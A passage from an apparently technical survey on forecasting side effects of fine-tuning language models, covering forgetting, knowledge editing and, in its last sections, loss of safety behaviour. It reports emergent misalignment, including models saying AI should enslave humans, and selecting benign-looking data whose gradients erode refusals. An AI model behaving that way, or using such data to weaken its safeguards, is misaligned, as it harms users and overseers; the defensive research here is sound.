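Weights that start at 1 barely have to change, but those that start at 0.05 have to grow many times over. When the weights start at 0.05, those for the first coordinate grow much faster because its input is larger. As a result, the output at (0, 1) changes by less than a fifth of the predicted amount, while the output at (1, 0) changes by about a fifth more than predicted. Feature learning can therefore make spillover smaller or larger than predicted.

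In the theory of Anguita and colleagues, fine-tuning can be lazy or rich, and in either case it may or may not depend on what the network learned in pretraining. Which of these happens depends on the size of the weights before pretraining, how that size is divided between layers, and the size of the new output weights. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let the network both reuse and refine its pretrained features. The same settings affected how well image networks and small transformers generalised after fine-tuning.

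These results show that fine-tuning can leave the lazy regime, but not how often this happens in language models. In the theory, the network's output is reset to zero and its output weights are replaced before fine-tuning. This is more like adding a new output layer than prompting a language model that already does the task fairly well. Malladi and colleagues found a worse fit to the kernel when they added a new output layer.

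### A warning from pretraining

Pretraining is a harder test of local forecasts. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints of a 77-million-parameter language model, made pairs of copies whose weights differed by one part in 100,000, and continued training each pair on identical data. When training resumed from step 2,000, the two copies predicted a different most likely next token in about 27% of cases after another 1,000 steps. From step 4,000, their predictions differed in only 1–1.5% of cases. The average loss stayed almost the same in both cases.

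They also devised a sensitivity score that uses a linear approximation to estimate how strongly the optimizer amplifies a tiny change in the weights. The score includes Adam's running averages of past gradients, because changing those had effects about as large as changing the weights. It was higher at step 2,000 than at step 4,000, as expected. But over ten checkpoints, the score's correlation with how far apart the two copies' updates ended up was 0.64, while two simpler quantities, the size of the update and the learning rate, each had a correlation of 0.98.

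Liu, Xie and colleagues then tested whether the score improved predictions for a training run not used to fit the predictor. Adding it to six simple measures reduced the error by 4% for the final difference in updates and by 6% for disagreement about tokens, but increased it by 3–4% for the other two outcomes. The evidence so far doesn't show a reliable benefit, but the score might still be useful, because with only three training runs their significance test could not have given a p-value below 0.25.

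This study examined divergence during continued pretraining, not spillover, and fine-tuning runs are often shorter and gentler. Its main lesson for spillover is that a local measure needs to predict better than learning rate and update size do before anyone relies on it over hundreds of steps.

### When a tangent-space forecast deserves trust

Errors can accumulate over training. A forecast is most credible for a short run with a small residual, on a task the pretrained model can already nearly do. For a longer run, one option is to stop a pilot run early and apply post-hoc linearization to a sample of off-target inputs. If the linearized model already misses much of the output change, there is little reason to trust it later in training.

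Whether a task looks linear can depend on the learning rate. On AG News, a news-classification task, the fixed kernel matched fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with Adam failed the linearity test. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate could have solved the task, but they chose a larger one when searching for the best accuracy. The forecast may therefore be wrong for the settings that perform best.

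Wider models should be closer to linear, at least in the limit. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) extends this result to pretrained networks, including the decoder transformers used as language models, by proving that their kernels stay stable if the networks are wide enough. Such theorems don't show that a particular model is close to linear. The CLIP results are consistent with an effect of width, since linearization captured the most in the largest model, but the three models also differed in other ways.

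Malladi and colleagues prove that if full fine-tuning with gradient descent is linear, then LoRA with a large enough rank has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. With a rank of 8, the match between the two kernels can be poor in any one layer. For a gradient of rank one, the typical random error in its squared length is about 50%, although errors in different layers partly cancel. Computing the overlap from the gradients of the LoRA parameters themselves is safer, and *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* computes its kernels this way. A low rank alone does not keep training linear. The unpenalized run on SST-2 used a rank of 8, and the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model's predictions and those of the linearized model was 0.54.

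## Do the measures predict what language models forget?

One direct way to test the measures on language models is to fine-tune a model many times, record which texts it predicts worse after each run, and check which measure would have identified those texts. Jin and Ren (2024) tested text similarity and gradients this way in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*. In the October 2025 version of their paper, both predicted forgetting poorly, while records of what the model had forgotten in other runs predicted it much better.

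### Text and gradients compared on OLMo

Jin and Ren fine-tuned OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B separately on each of 85 tasks, such as translation, summarization and question answering. Each run trained all the parameters for 1,000 steps. They then measured how much the loss had risen on 141,876 passages from Dolma, the public text collection on which the OLMo models were pretrained. Each passage was 2,048 tokens long. This gave about 12 million pairs of a task and a passage for each model, which they compared with four kinds of measure:

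- **Word overlap** between the task's examples and the passage, with more weight on rare words (TF-IDF).
- **Representation similarity**, the cosine between vectors that a language model computes for the two texts. The vectors came from OLMo-1B's last layer or from one of two models built for comparing texts, SBERT and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small.
- **Gradient with weight change**, the inner product of the passage's loss gradient before fine-tuning and the parameter change that fine-tuning made. This is post-hoc linearization applied to the loss.
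- **Gradient with gradient**, the negative inner product of the passage's loss gradient and the task's loss gradient. It does not need the fine-tuned model.

Jin and Ren shrank the gradients and weight changes by random projection to save storage. The table gives each measure's ordinary (Pearson) and rank (Spearman) correlation with forgetting.

| Measure | OLMo-1B, Pearson | OLMo-1B, Spearman | OLMo-7B, Pearson | OLMo-7B, Spearman |
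|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | −0.049 | −0.035 | 0.048 | 0.137 |
| OpenAI embedding | 0.050 | 0.073 | 0.165 | 0.224 |
| SBERT | 0.053 | 0.072 | 0.055 | 0.094 |
| OLMo-1B last layer | 0.021 | 0.017 | 0.059 | 0.062 |
| Gradient with weight change | −0.003 | −0.009 | −0.004 | −0.004 |
| Gradient with gradient | 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Forgetting after another task | 0.582 | 0.410 | 0.400 | 0.367 |

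On OLMo-1B, every similarity measure had a correlation with forgetting below 0.1 in absolute value. The best Pearson correlation, 0.061, corresponds to less than half a percent of the variance. On OLMo-7B, the OpenAI embedding did somewhat better, but the gradient measures had correlations close to zero.

The last row gives the average correlation between forgetting after one task and forgetting after another. It shows that the low values above it are not due only to noise in measuring forgetting, since noise would not repeat from one task to the next.

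Jin and Ren did not include parameter movement or output change on the new task. Both measures give only one value per run, so they cannot show which passages the model forgets.

### Predicting from past forgetting

Jin and Ren arranged their results in a matrix with one row per task and one column per passage, and approximated it with a matrix of low rank. At rank 1, the approximation is

forgetting of passage j after task i ≈ a_i × b_j

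where a_i is the strength of the task's effect and b_j is the sensitivity of the passage. The order in which the model forgets passages is then the same for every task. Each further rank adds another product of this kind, which lets different tasks affect different passages.

A rank-1 approximation gave an R² above 0.5 on the OLMo models, and a rank-3 approximation gave at least 0.69. These figures measure fit to known data, not predictive accuracy, but a rank-3 approximation would explain only about 4% of the variance in a matrix of pure noise with 85 rows. Most of the pattern therefore comes from a few simple components. Some of these depend on the task. For example, OLMo-7B forgot passages from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, less after summarization tasks and more after certain paraphrasing tasks. But even fine-tuning on shuffled data caused forgetting that correlated strongly with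 the average forgetting across ordinary tasks.

Jin and Ren predicted forgetting after a new task using matrix completion, the method that recommender systems use to guess a person's ratings from a few known ones. After fine-tuning on the new task, they measured forgetting on 30 random examples, then used the matrix of results from earlier tasks to estimate forgetting on the rest. In one test, they predicted which of OLMo-7B-Instruct's correct answers would become wrong. The F1 score, which combines the share of predicted cases that are right with the share of actual cases found, was 58.2, compared with 6.4 for random guessing.

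Simpler methods came close to that score. A model that only added a task effect to an example effect scored 55.8, and one that compared text embeddings, with extra layers trained on past forgetting, scored 57.2. Most of the success therefore seems to come from learning which examples are easily forgotten in general. On unfamiliar kinds of task, all the methods scored between 42.9 and 44.1, and matrix factorization, the best method on familiar tasks, came last. Matrix factorization had a larger advantage in predicting the size of the loss increase in MPT, an older open model, where its error on familiar tasks was 22% lower than the additive model's. On OLMo-7B, its error was only 3.5% lower.

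Matrix completion needs 30 results from the fine-tuned model, which means it is not strictly a forecast. A variant collects these results after the first 10% of training instead. Both versions also need dozens of earlier fine-tuning runs, so the method mainly suits developers who fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

Jin and Ren used the predictions to choose which old passages to mix into the fine-tuning data, favoring those the model was likely to forget. This reduced forgetting on other old passages significantly more than choosing at random did, while choosing by gradient products brought no improvement. However, they found no significant benefit on standard benchmarks.

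The simple pattern may also weaken as models improve. With 19 tasks, a rank-3 approximation had an R² above 0.88 for the older models Pythia and MPT, but about 0.75 for OLMo-7B and 0.65 for OLMo2. In an experiment with rotated digits, the pattern was simpler when the new rotations were outside the range the network had already learned. Jin and Ren suggest that broader knowledge makes forgetting more complicated.

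### An earlier test of the tangent kernel

Gradients had done better in an earlier study. In *What Will My Model Forget?* (2024), Jin and Ren corrected one wrong answer at a time and predicted which correct answers the model would forget. Some of the forgetting was hard to explain from the texts. For example, correcting an answer about research methods in public relations made FLAN-T5 fail to recognize that two questions about losing weight meant the same thing.

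One of their forecasts applied the earlier kernel formula to a single training example, using the actual change in the model's raw scores on that example instead of the residual. The forecast therefore combines the tangent kernel with output change on the new task. The full kernel required too much computation, so they used the kernel of the output layer alone, which is correct if only that layer trains.

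The table compares its F1 scores with those of two other methods. The frequency method predicts that the model will forget whatever it has often forgotten before. The learned method trains a language model to produce vectors whose inner products predict forgetting, and also uses how often the model has forgotten something before.

| Model and parameters trained | Frequency | Output-layer kernel | Learned similarity |
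|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, output layer | 63.0 | 69.6 | 79.3 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, output layer | 60.0 | 68.4 | 67.8 |
| FLAN-T5 3B, output layer | 63.6 | 59.0 | 65.9 |
| BART0, all parameters | 55.8 | 43.3 | 67.2 |
| FLAN-T5 Large, all parameters | 48.4 | 12.7 | 51.5 |

When only the output layer was trained, the kernel predicted forgetting better than frequency did in two of three models, without using any data on past forgetting. This is evidence that gradients can predict side effects in language models when the kernel is right. When all the parameters were trained, the kernel did much worse than frequency. But it covered only the last layer, so this result is not evidence against the full tangent kernel.

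Learned similarity did best in four of the five cases, but much of its success on new kinds of task came from frequency information. On those tasks with BART0, it scored 50.1 with this information and 34.9 without it, while frequency alone scored 46.2.

### Evidence for gradient similarity

*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (Yang, Zhan and colleagues, January 2026) seems to contradict the OLMo results. Yang, Zhan and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to five Qwen and Llama models, trained each model on the questions it got wrong, and counted how many of its correct answers became wrong. They also computed the inner product between the loss gradients of the correctly answered questions and those of the training questions. If this product is negative, a small training step should raise the loss on the correctly answered question.

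Yang and colleagues took the questions with negative products and compared the most negative third with the least negative third. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen 1.5B forgot 137 questions in the most negative third (48.9%) and 4 in the least negative third (1.4%). The most negative third had at least three times as many forgotten questions in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

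The exception was Llama 3B on MedQA, a set of medical questions, where the two groups lost 32 and 28 answers. The model forgot 101 answers in total, and nearly all its questions had negative products, so the middle third, which this comparison leaves out, must have lost more than either extreme.

Differences in confidence could explain part of the main result. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct answer's raw score has magnitude 0.01 if the model gives that answer a probability of 99%, and 0.49, about fifty times as large, if the probability is 51%. Correct answers given with low confidence therefore tend to have larger gradients and larger products, and they also need less change to become wrong. Ranking questions by confidence alone might pick out many of the same ones, but Yang and colleagues do not report this comparison. The sign of the product adds little information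 in the MMLU example, because the group sizes imply that about 840 of the 877 correctly answered questions had negative products.

Their training experiments give stronger evidence that conflicting gradients cause forgetting. Their method updates a parameter only if, to first order, the update should reduce the loss on both sets of questions. When the method had access to every correctly answered question, Qwen 1.5B learned 168 new MMLU answers and forgot none. Ordinary training also taught it 168 new answers but made it forget 188. Orthogonal gradient descent cut forgetting to 6 answers, but the model learned only 128 new ones.

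The method was tested on the same questions whose gradients it uses, so the finding that nothing was forgotten is weak evidence. A better test left some of the correctly answered questions out of the gradient calculation. On these questions, the method reduced forgetting by 58–82% across four datasets compared with ordinary training. Models trained with it also forgot less and learned more than models trained with old questions mixed into the data.

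### Why the results might conflict

The weight-change measure in the OLMo study uses the parameter change that actually happened, so it is free of errors from averaging a task's gradients or assuming the wrong optimizer. If the loss were linear in the parameters and the inner products were exact, the measure's correlation with forgetting would be 1, but it was about zero. So although averaging may weaken the gradient-with-gradient measure, it cannot be the main problem. Yang and colleagues also base their theory on the average gradient of the whole training set.

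Comparing only the top and bottom thirds exaggerates a relationship, but not by enough to explain this gap either. Suppose the model forgets 21% of questions overall, as Qwen 1.5B did, and similarity correlates at 0.06 with an underlying tendency to be forgotten. Under a normal distribution, the model would forget about 23% of the top third and 20% of the bottom third, but the reported rates were 48.9% and 1.4%. If the other 47 forgotten questions were all in the middle third, the correlation between a question's group and whether the model forgot it would be about 0.47.

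The remaining explanations are conjectures, because neither study tests them.

**Text length.** Under squared error, suppose the model's old error at an off-target input is e and its output changes by δ. The loss then changes by

eδ + ½δ²

A gradient product estimates only the first term. The average of the second term is spillover. If old errors are as often positive as negative, the first term mostly cancels over a long text, but the second does not, because it is never negative. If each error is randomly +1 or −1 and the output changes by 0.1 at each of 2,048 tokens, the average of the first term is about 0.002 in size and the average of the second is 0.005. For a single token, the first term is 0.1 in size and the second is still 0.005.

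Gradient products could therefore work well for one-letter answers and poorly for long passages. The second term might also explain why the model gets worse on the same passages after fine-tuning on many different tasks, since it depends on how sensitive the outputs are and not on whether the change helps. But this explanation is probably incomplete, because in the example the first term would still have a correlation of about 0.4 with the total if the second term varied between passages with a standard deviation of 0.005.

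Projecting two vectors to k numbers adds a random error of about 1/√k to the cosine between them. With k = 10,000, the error is 0.01. An error of that size would reduce a perfect correlation to 0.05 if the true cosines varied by only about 0.0005. Variation that small is possible in a model with a billion parameters, where the cosine between unrelated directions is typically about 0.00003. Yang and colleagues calculated the contribution of each parameter separately, so their products did not need projection.

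The OLMo runs may have moved the parameters too far for gradients computed at the start to remain useful. The Qwen run probably stayed closer to its starting parameters, since it used plain gradient descent with a very small learning rate and the model learned to answer only a quarter of the questions it had got wrong. The training method in the Qwen study also uses gradients at the current parameters, so it needs the linear approximation to hold only over each step, not the whole run.

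Jin and Ren report one correlation for each measure in each model, while Yang and colleagues compare questions within a single run. If some tasks have much larger gradients than others without causing more forgetting, pooling the tasks would hide a relationship that exists within each one.

Neither study tests tangent-space overlap as a predictor of spillover. Both measure forgetting and use gradients of the loss, which depend on the old labels.

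### Side effects of knowledge editing

Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a model, often by calculating a weight update directly instead of training. Many editing methods treat a layer's weight matrix W as a memory. The layer receives a vector k, called the key, which represents a subject such as "United Kingdom". It returns Wk, which helps to determine the answer. To change the answer, the method adds a matrix Δ to W so that the output for k changes by a desired amount r. The output for any other key k′ then changes by Δk′. This change is exactly linear, so the theory of linear models applies to the layer's output, although later layers can change the effect.

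Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, define a measure called editability, which for a common type of editor is

E = kᵀC⁻¹k ÷ μ

Here C is the sum of k′k′ᵀ over keys collected from ordinary text, and μ is the strength of a penalty on changing the outputs for those keys. Editability is high when the key's direction is rare among keys from ordinary text. Liu and colleagues prove that the edit produces a fraction E/(1 + E) of the desired change.

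The same algebra gives the total squared change in the layer's outputs for the ordinary keys:

‖r‖² · E ÷ (μ(1 + E)²)

The table gives this change in units of ‖r‖²/μ. The last column divides it by the square of the share achieved, so that edits completed to different degrees can be compared.

| Editability | Share of edit achieved | Off-target change | Off-target change, adjusted for share achieved |
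|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.16 | 4 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.16 | 0.25 |

For a given amount of change to the target fact, an edit with higher editability therefore disturbs other outputs less. But with a fixed penalty, an edit with very low editability barely changes the target fact, so it also has little effect on other outputs.

Liu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in 10,000 edits to GPT-J and a Llama model. Edits with low editability tended to fail but changed the scores for unrelated facts very little, while edits with high editability succeeded more often and did more damage. The formula predicts that damage starts to fall once editability exceeds 1, but they do not report such a fall. One possible reason is that the formula covers keys from ordinary text, while the experiment tested particular facts, whose keys may lie closer to the edited key.

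Their editor, GEDIT, adjusts μ for each edit so that every edit has the same editability. With an editability of 2, for example, each edit would achieve two-thirds of the desired change. GEDIT also blocks any change along the directions that ordinary keys use most. Adding this restriction to an existing editor, AlphaEdit, raised its success rate on the Llama model from zero to 77.8% after 10,000 successive edits. Without the restriction, the repeated edits had destroyed the model's ability to answer.

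However, the total change in a layer's outputs did not reliably predict damage. At some stages, GEDIT changed the outputs for ordinary keys more than another editor, HSE, yet preserved unrelated facts better. Liu and colleagues attribute this to GEDIT's protection of the most-used directions. This suggests that the effect on the model's answers depends on which part of a layer's output changes, so a measure computed at one layer can give a wrong estimate of spillover in the final output.

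*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) instead measures sensitivity through the loss on data that represents the model's general capabilities. It restricts each update to directions where this loss has low curvature, so that the loss rises only slowly as the parameters move. It measures curvature with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which under squared error is the population tangent kernel of the capability data.

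In the earlier linear model with the kernel diag(1, 0.01), restricting an edit to one parameter can reduce spillover. Suppose the edit must raise the output at (1, 1) by 1. Gradient descent changes the parameters by (0.5, 0.5), causing a spillover of about 0.126. Changing only the second parameter requires a change of (0, 1), causing a spillover of 0.005, even though the parameters move about 40% further. The same restriction would make an edit at (1, 0) impossible, because that output does not depend on the second parameter.

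The full curvature matrix for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs would have about 280 trillion entries. *CrispEdit* approximates it with K-FAC, which uses two matrices with about 34 million entries in total. An editing method can tolerate some error in this approximation because it only has to avoid the most sensitive directions, but forecasting spillover also requires estimating the size of the response in the remaining directions.

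## Can the measures predict changes in safety behaviour?

Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests and give honest, harmless advice. Later fine-tuning can weaken this behaviour even when the new data is unrelated to safety. Two surprising cases prompted much of the recent research on predicting such changes.

### Narrow training, broad change

The first case is emergent misalignment, in which a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly in general. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and no comment. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding requests. It also gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to eight questions unrelated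 to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, while a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time.

Awasthi and colleagues describe the second case, weird generalization. A model that learned to use archaic bird names took on a nineteenth-century persona, which changed its answers to questions unrelated to birds. The bird names were harmless, so broad change does not require harmful training data.

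Awasthi and colleagues offer tangent-space overlap as a "plausible" explanation for both cases. They did not test it on language models, and they say confirming it would take a more detailed study of real fine-tuning.

The control experiments of Betley and colleagues suggest that overlap alone is not enough. One control model, trained on secure answers to the same 6,000 requests, did not become misaligned. Overlap computed from the requests would be the same for the secure and insecure answers. The residual might explain some of the difference, because GPT-4o already rarely wrote insecure code and so had less to learn from secure answers. It might also explain why a second control model, trained on insecure code that users had explicitly requested, did not become misaligned, since insecure code is a less surprising answer to such a request. Betley and colleagues attribute that result to the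 intent the answers seem to show.

A third control model learned to comply with harmful requests. This should take a large change in a model that normally refuses, yet it did not produce the same broad misalignment. Predicting safety behaviour therefore requires knowing how the outputs will change as well as how much, but the spillover theorem gives only a minimum size for the change.

Similarity between the test and training prompts also mattered. Asking the fine-tuned models to answer as Python code raised the misalignment rate in all of them, including some that had given no misaligned answers to the plain questions. A model trained on number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666, was most misaligned when the questions resembled its training prompts. These results support measuring input distance by format, but prompts with similar formats probably have similar gradients too.

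### The Overlap Score

Springer and colleagues tested a gradient-based measure on language models. For each weight matrix, their Overlap Score is

OS = (PΔ)ᵀ F (PΔ)

where Δ is the change in the weights, written as one long list, and P is a random projection that shortens the list to 4,096 numbers. F is a Fisher matrix computed from projected gradients on 100 safe answers. The score is therefore a Fisher-weighted distance with safe answers as the off-target inputs. It is high when the update moves the weights a long way in directions that strongly affect those answers.

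They fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and then gave each model 520 harmful requests. Another model rated the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the average ratings.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, full | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
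| Random instructions (Alpaca) | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| School mathematics | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| Instructions selected by gradient (Alpaca) | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

In full fine-tuning, the two bad-advice datasets had scores similar to those of the openly harmful data, while the first three datasets had much lower scores. Springer and colleagues show this in plots and do not report a correlation.

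The score did not predict all of the damage. Mathematics problems had a low score but raised Qwen's harmfulness rating from 1.24 to 3.42, close to the 3.98 for openly harmful data. The selected instructions did as much damage to Llama as the bad advice did, but the score did not separate them from the benign datasets. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship with harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA may introduce new dominant directions into the weights, or that its effects depend more on curvature.

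The score is meant to assess risk before deployment, but it uses the final weight change from fine-tuning, so it is not strictly a forecast.

The score might partly measure the size of the update, because it grows with the square of the parameter movement and the random projection adds an error that depends on size but not direction. An update perpendicular to every safe-answer gradient would still get about 1/4,096 of the score of an equally large update aligned with all of them. In a layer with four million weights, this error is about a thousand times the true score of a typical random update. Springer and colleagues don't check whether parameter movement alone would have ranked the datasets just as well.

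### How curvature can bend an update

A random update to a large model would hardly affect safety if safety depended on only a few directions. With 100 sensitive directions among a billion parameters, on average only a ten-millionth of the update's squared length would lie along them. Springer and colleagues argue that real fine-tuning does more damage than this because its updates are not random and because they turn during training. After a short training time t, the parameters have moved by about

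−t · g + (t²/2) · Hg

where g is the first gradient of the fine-tuning loss and H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Even if g has no component along the sensitive directions, Hg can have one.

For example, suppose a model's output is a + ab at the training input and 10b at the off-target input, and both parameters start at zero. The first step changes only a, because b has no effect on the training output while a is zero. Once a is positive, raising b also raises the training output, so later steps change both. If training proceeds in very small steps until the training output reaches 1, a ends at 0.79 and b at 0.27, and the off-target output changes by 2.7. The tangent kernel between the two inputs is zero at the start, so it predicts no change.

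Not all bending is this hard to forecast. For squared error,

H = J_Sᵀ J_S + the sum over examples of residual × second derivatives of the output

The first part depends only on the starting Jacobians, and the kernel formula already includes its effects. The second part causes the error in the example, but it shrinks with the residual, so the kernel formula can still work for small edits. The curvature argument is a stronger objection to forecasts that use only the first gradient. It is also an objection to methods that identify the sensitive directions once, before training, and then keep updates out of them.

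Springer and colleagues' proof of a fourth-power law for safety loss also has a gap. It subtracts an error term of order t³, which exceeds a t⁴ term when t is small enough. The law may still hold in many cases, but the published bounds don't establish it.

### Does safety have its own directions?

Several defences assume that safety training changes the weights along identifiable directions, which later fine-tuning could avoid. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues tested this in five Llama and Qwen models (*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025). They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and took the strongest directions of the difference as a candidate "safety subspace". Then they fine-tuned the safety-trained models on either 20,000 mathematics problems or 4,000 harmful answers.

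Updates from training on harmful answers were no more concentrated in the candidate subspace than those from training on mathematics. In both cases, the share inside the subspace was about what random directions would give. However, the part inside the subspace affected behaviour more than an equally large random part. It improved mathematical performance more after training on mathematics, and raised harmfulness more after training on harmful answers.

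They also removed the candidate directions from an update trained on a mixture of mathematics and harmful data. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. Removing the candidate directions reduced mathematical ability more than removing random directions did, and reduced harmfulness at about the same rate.

Ponkshe and colleagues then looked elsewhere for a safety subspace by comparing the main directions of different updates. They measured overlap as the mean squared cosine of the principal angles, which Doan and colleagues also use to compare tasks. If safety had its own directions, updates that strengthen it and those that weaken it should share them, but the mathematical and harmful updates overlapped most. In models that had received only safety training, the safety and mathematical updates overlapped most. Similarly, activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not always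 overlap more with each other than with those from mathematical prompts.

These findings are compatible with overlap causing safety loss, because overlap only requires fine-tuning and safety behaviour to depend on some of the same directions, whether or not other behaviours also depend on them. Springer and colleagues cite a pruning experiment in which removing a chosen 3% of weights destroyed safety behaviour, while removing a random 3% had little effect. This could happen even if the chosen weights also matter for mathematics.

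The disagreement is about the start of training. Springer and colleagues explain damage from benign data by assuming that training starts out nearly perpendicular to the sensitive directions and then curves towards them. Ponkshe and colleagues found more overlap between mathematical and safety updates than chance would produce, so curvature might not be needed to explain the damage. But they compared updates at the end of training, when the path could already have curved. Measuring the overlap at the first step and throughout training would help to separate the two explanations.

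Ponkshe and colleagues' results do not rule out every kind of safety subspace. They projected updates onto directions on one side of each weight matrix, so a block of directions that looks entangled could still contain a smaller set that mostly affects safety. Safe answers may also be most sensitive to directions other than those that safety training changed.

### Forecasts from the gradients of training examples

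Gradients can identify harmful training examples before fine-tuning. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which He, Xia and Henderson selected harmless-looking examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful answers more than those of refusals. After the model was fine-tuned on 100 of these examples, attacks on it succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after fine-tuning on 100 random examples.

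The selected instructions in the table above come from that study, which chose them using Llama 2. In full fine-tuning, they did more damage than random instructions to both newer models, so the prediction also held for models it was not made for. With LoRA, they did more damage than random instructions to Qwen but not to the newer Llama model.

Reddy and colleagues scaled up this approach to filter Tulu 3, a public dataset of 939,343 fine-tuning examples. They removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack and mostly kept their abilities. Filtering the examples by having a language model judge their text was less effective.

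Their test on emergent misalignment gives weaker support for forecasting. They compared gradients from insecure and secure code with gradients from misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. In random pairs of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure example had the more similar gradient 60.4% of the time for Qwen and 86.5% for Mistral (chance is 50%). However, both the gradients and the misaligned answers came from models that were already misaligned. The result helps to trace the misalignment to its source, but does not show that the starting model's gradients would have predicted it.

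*GradShield* (2026) uses only the starting model to estimate how much a training step on each example would lower a safety score. It calculates this from the inner product of the parameter update and the gradient of the score. This is the first-order rule applied to a safety score instead of an output, and its theoretical error grows with the number of steps. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) uses a related measure, an update's projection onto dangerous directions minus its projection onto safe ones. It found that parameters drifted steadily towards the dangerous directions during benign fine-tuning.

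Fine-tuning on benign examples can damage safety behaviour even when gradient conflict is low. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) compared the benign examples whose gradients conflicted most and least with safety behaviour. In one setting, the attack success rate was 83.0% with high-conflict examples and 54.2% with low-conflict ones. Low-conflict sets of only 100 examples produced rates above 52% in every setting. Gradient conflict helped predict how severe the damage would be but left much of it unpredicted. This fits the curvature argument, although the experiment doesn't test whether curvature caused the damage.

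### Forecasts from features and activations

Another explanation of emergent misalignment is that training that strengthens one feature, a direction in a model's activations that stands for a concept, can also strengthen features with similar directions. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions if their directions are not all perpendicular, which is called superposition. For example, if the directions for insecure code and harmful intent had a cosine of 0.3, moving activations by 1 along the first would also move them by 0.3 along the second.

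Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues apply this idea in a 2026 paper on feature superposition. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues measured how similar the training data was to a harmful direction and reported a shared geometry that pushes answers towards harm. This similarity is a form of overlap measured in activations rather than parameters.

Activation directions can be found before fine-tuning. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and can still steer the finished model. Reddy and colleagues describe DataShield, a forecasting method that finds the direction separating compliance from refusal and ranks training documents by how far they shift activations along it.

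Zhang and colleagues tested whether activations could predict which questions an emergently misaligned model would answer badly. Before fine-tuning, they measured how much of each test question's activation lay along the 128 main directions of the training prompts' activations. In the middle layer of 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, this measure explained 84% of the variation in how closely the shift in a question's activation matched the shifts in the training prompts' activations, compared with 3% for random directions. In the last layer, the training directions explained only 26%.

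This forecasts a change inside the model, not whether its answers become harmful. The inner product of two gradients also depends on the error signals passed back from the answers. A measure based on prompts alone leaves these out, so it would give the same forecast for secure and insecure answers to the same coding requests.

Zhang and colleagues also predicted harmfulness scores directly from activations recorded before fine-tuning, with an R² of 20–50% on held-out questions. But they trained the predictor on other questions' scores after the same kind of fine-tuning, so this is not a strict forecast either.

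*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) gives experimental evidence that how a model represents a context internally affects how far training spreads. Before teaching a model a new behaviour under a special prompt, the researchers trained it to respond to that prompt much as it did to its default prompt. The behaviour then spread more widely in all nine conditions. For cheating on tasks under a "Playful Mentor" prompt, a measure of how confined the behaviour was to its training context fell from 18.5 points to about zero. The prompts' wording had not changed, so a distance between texts could not have predicted the difference.

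### Forecasts from the trained behaviour

The closest relative of output change on the training task is the rate at which a model shows the trained behaviour on new questions from the training domain. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested whether this rate predicts behaviour elsewhere. They trained five models to give unsafe advice on medicine or extreme sports, or to flatter users, and varied the training settings. Their formula is

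Φ⁻¹(rate in another domain) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a normal distribution. The intercept α and slope β come from earlier fine-tuning runs. With α = −2 and β = 0.6, for example, rates of 50%, 90% and 98% in the training domain correspond to about 2%, 11% and 22% in the other domain.

For each of the 14 pairs of domains pooled in the main analysis, a single line fitted all five models with an R² of at least 0.9. Predictions for a model left out of the fit were less accurate, with a median R² of 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Some models also differed clearly from the rest. For training on sports and testing on medicine, for example, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

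Mukherjee and colleagues found that LoRA and weight decay, which penalizes large weights, barely changed the slope. Both reduced unsafe advice in other domains mainly by making the model learn less in the training domain. But restricting training to the last three layers lowered the slope for unsafe advice. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.37 when training only the last three layers and 0.63 when training only the first three. These results fit the idea that off-target change depends on both how much the model learns and which directions it can use, and that the slope plays a role similar to that of overlap.

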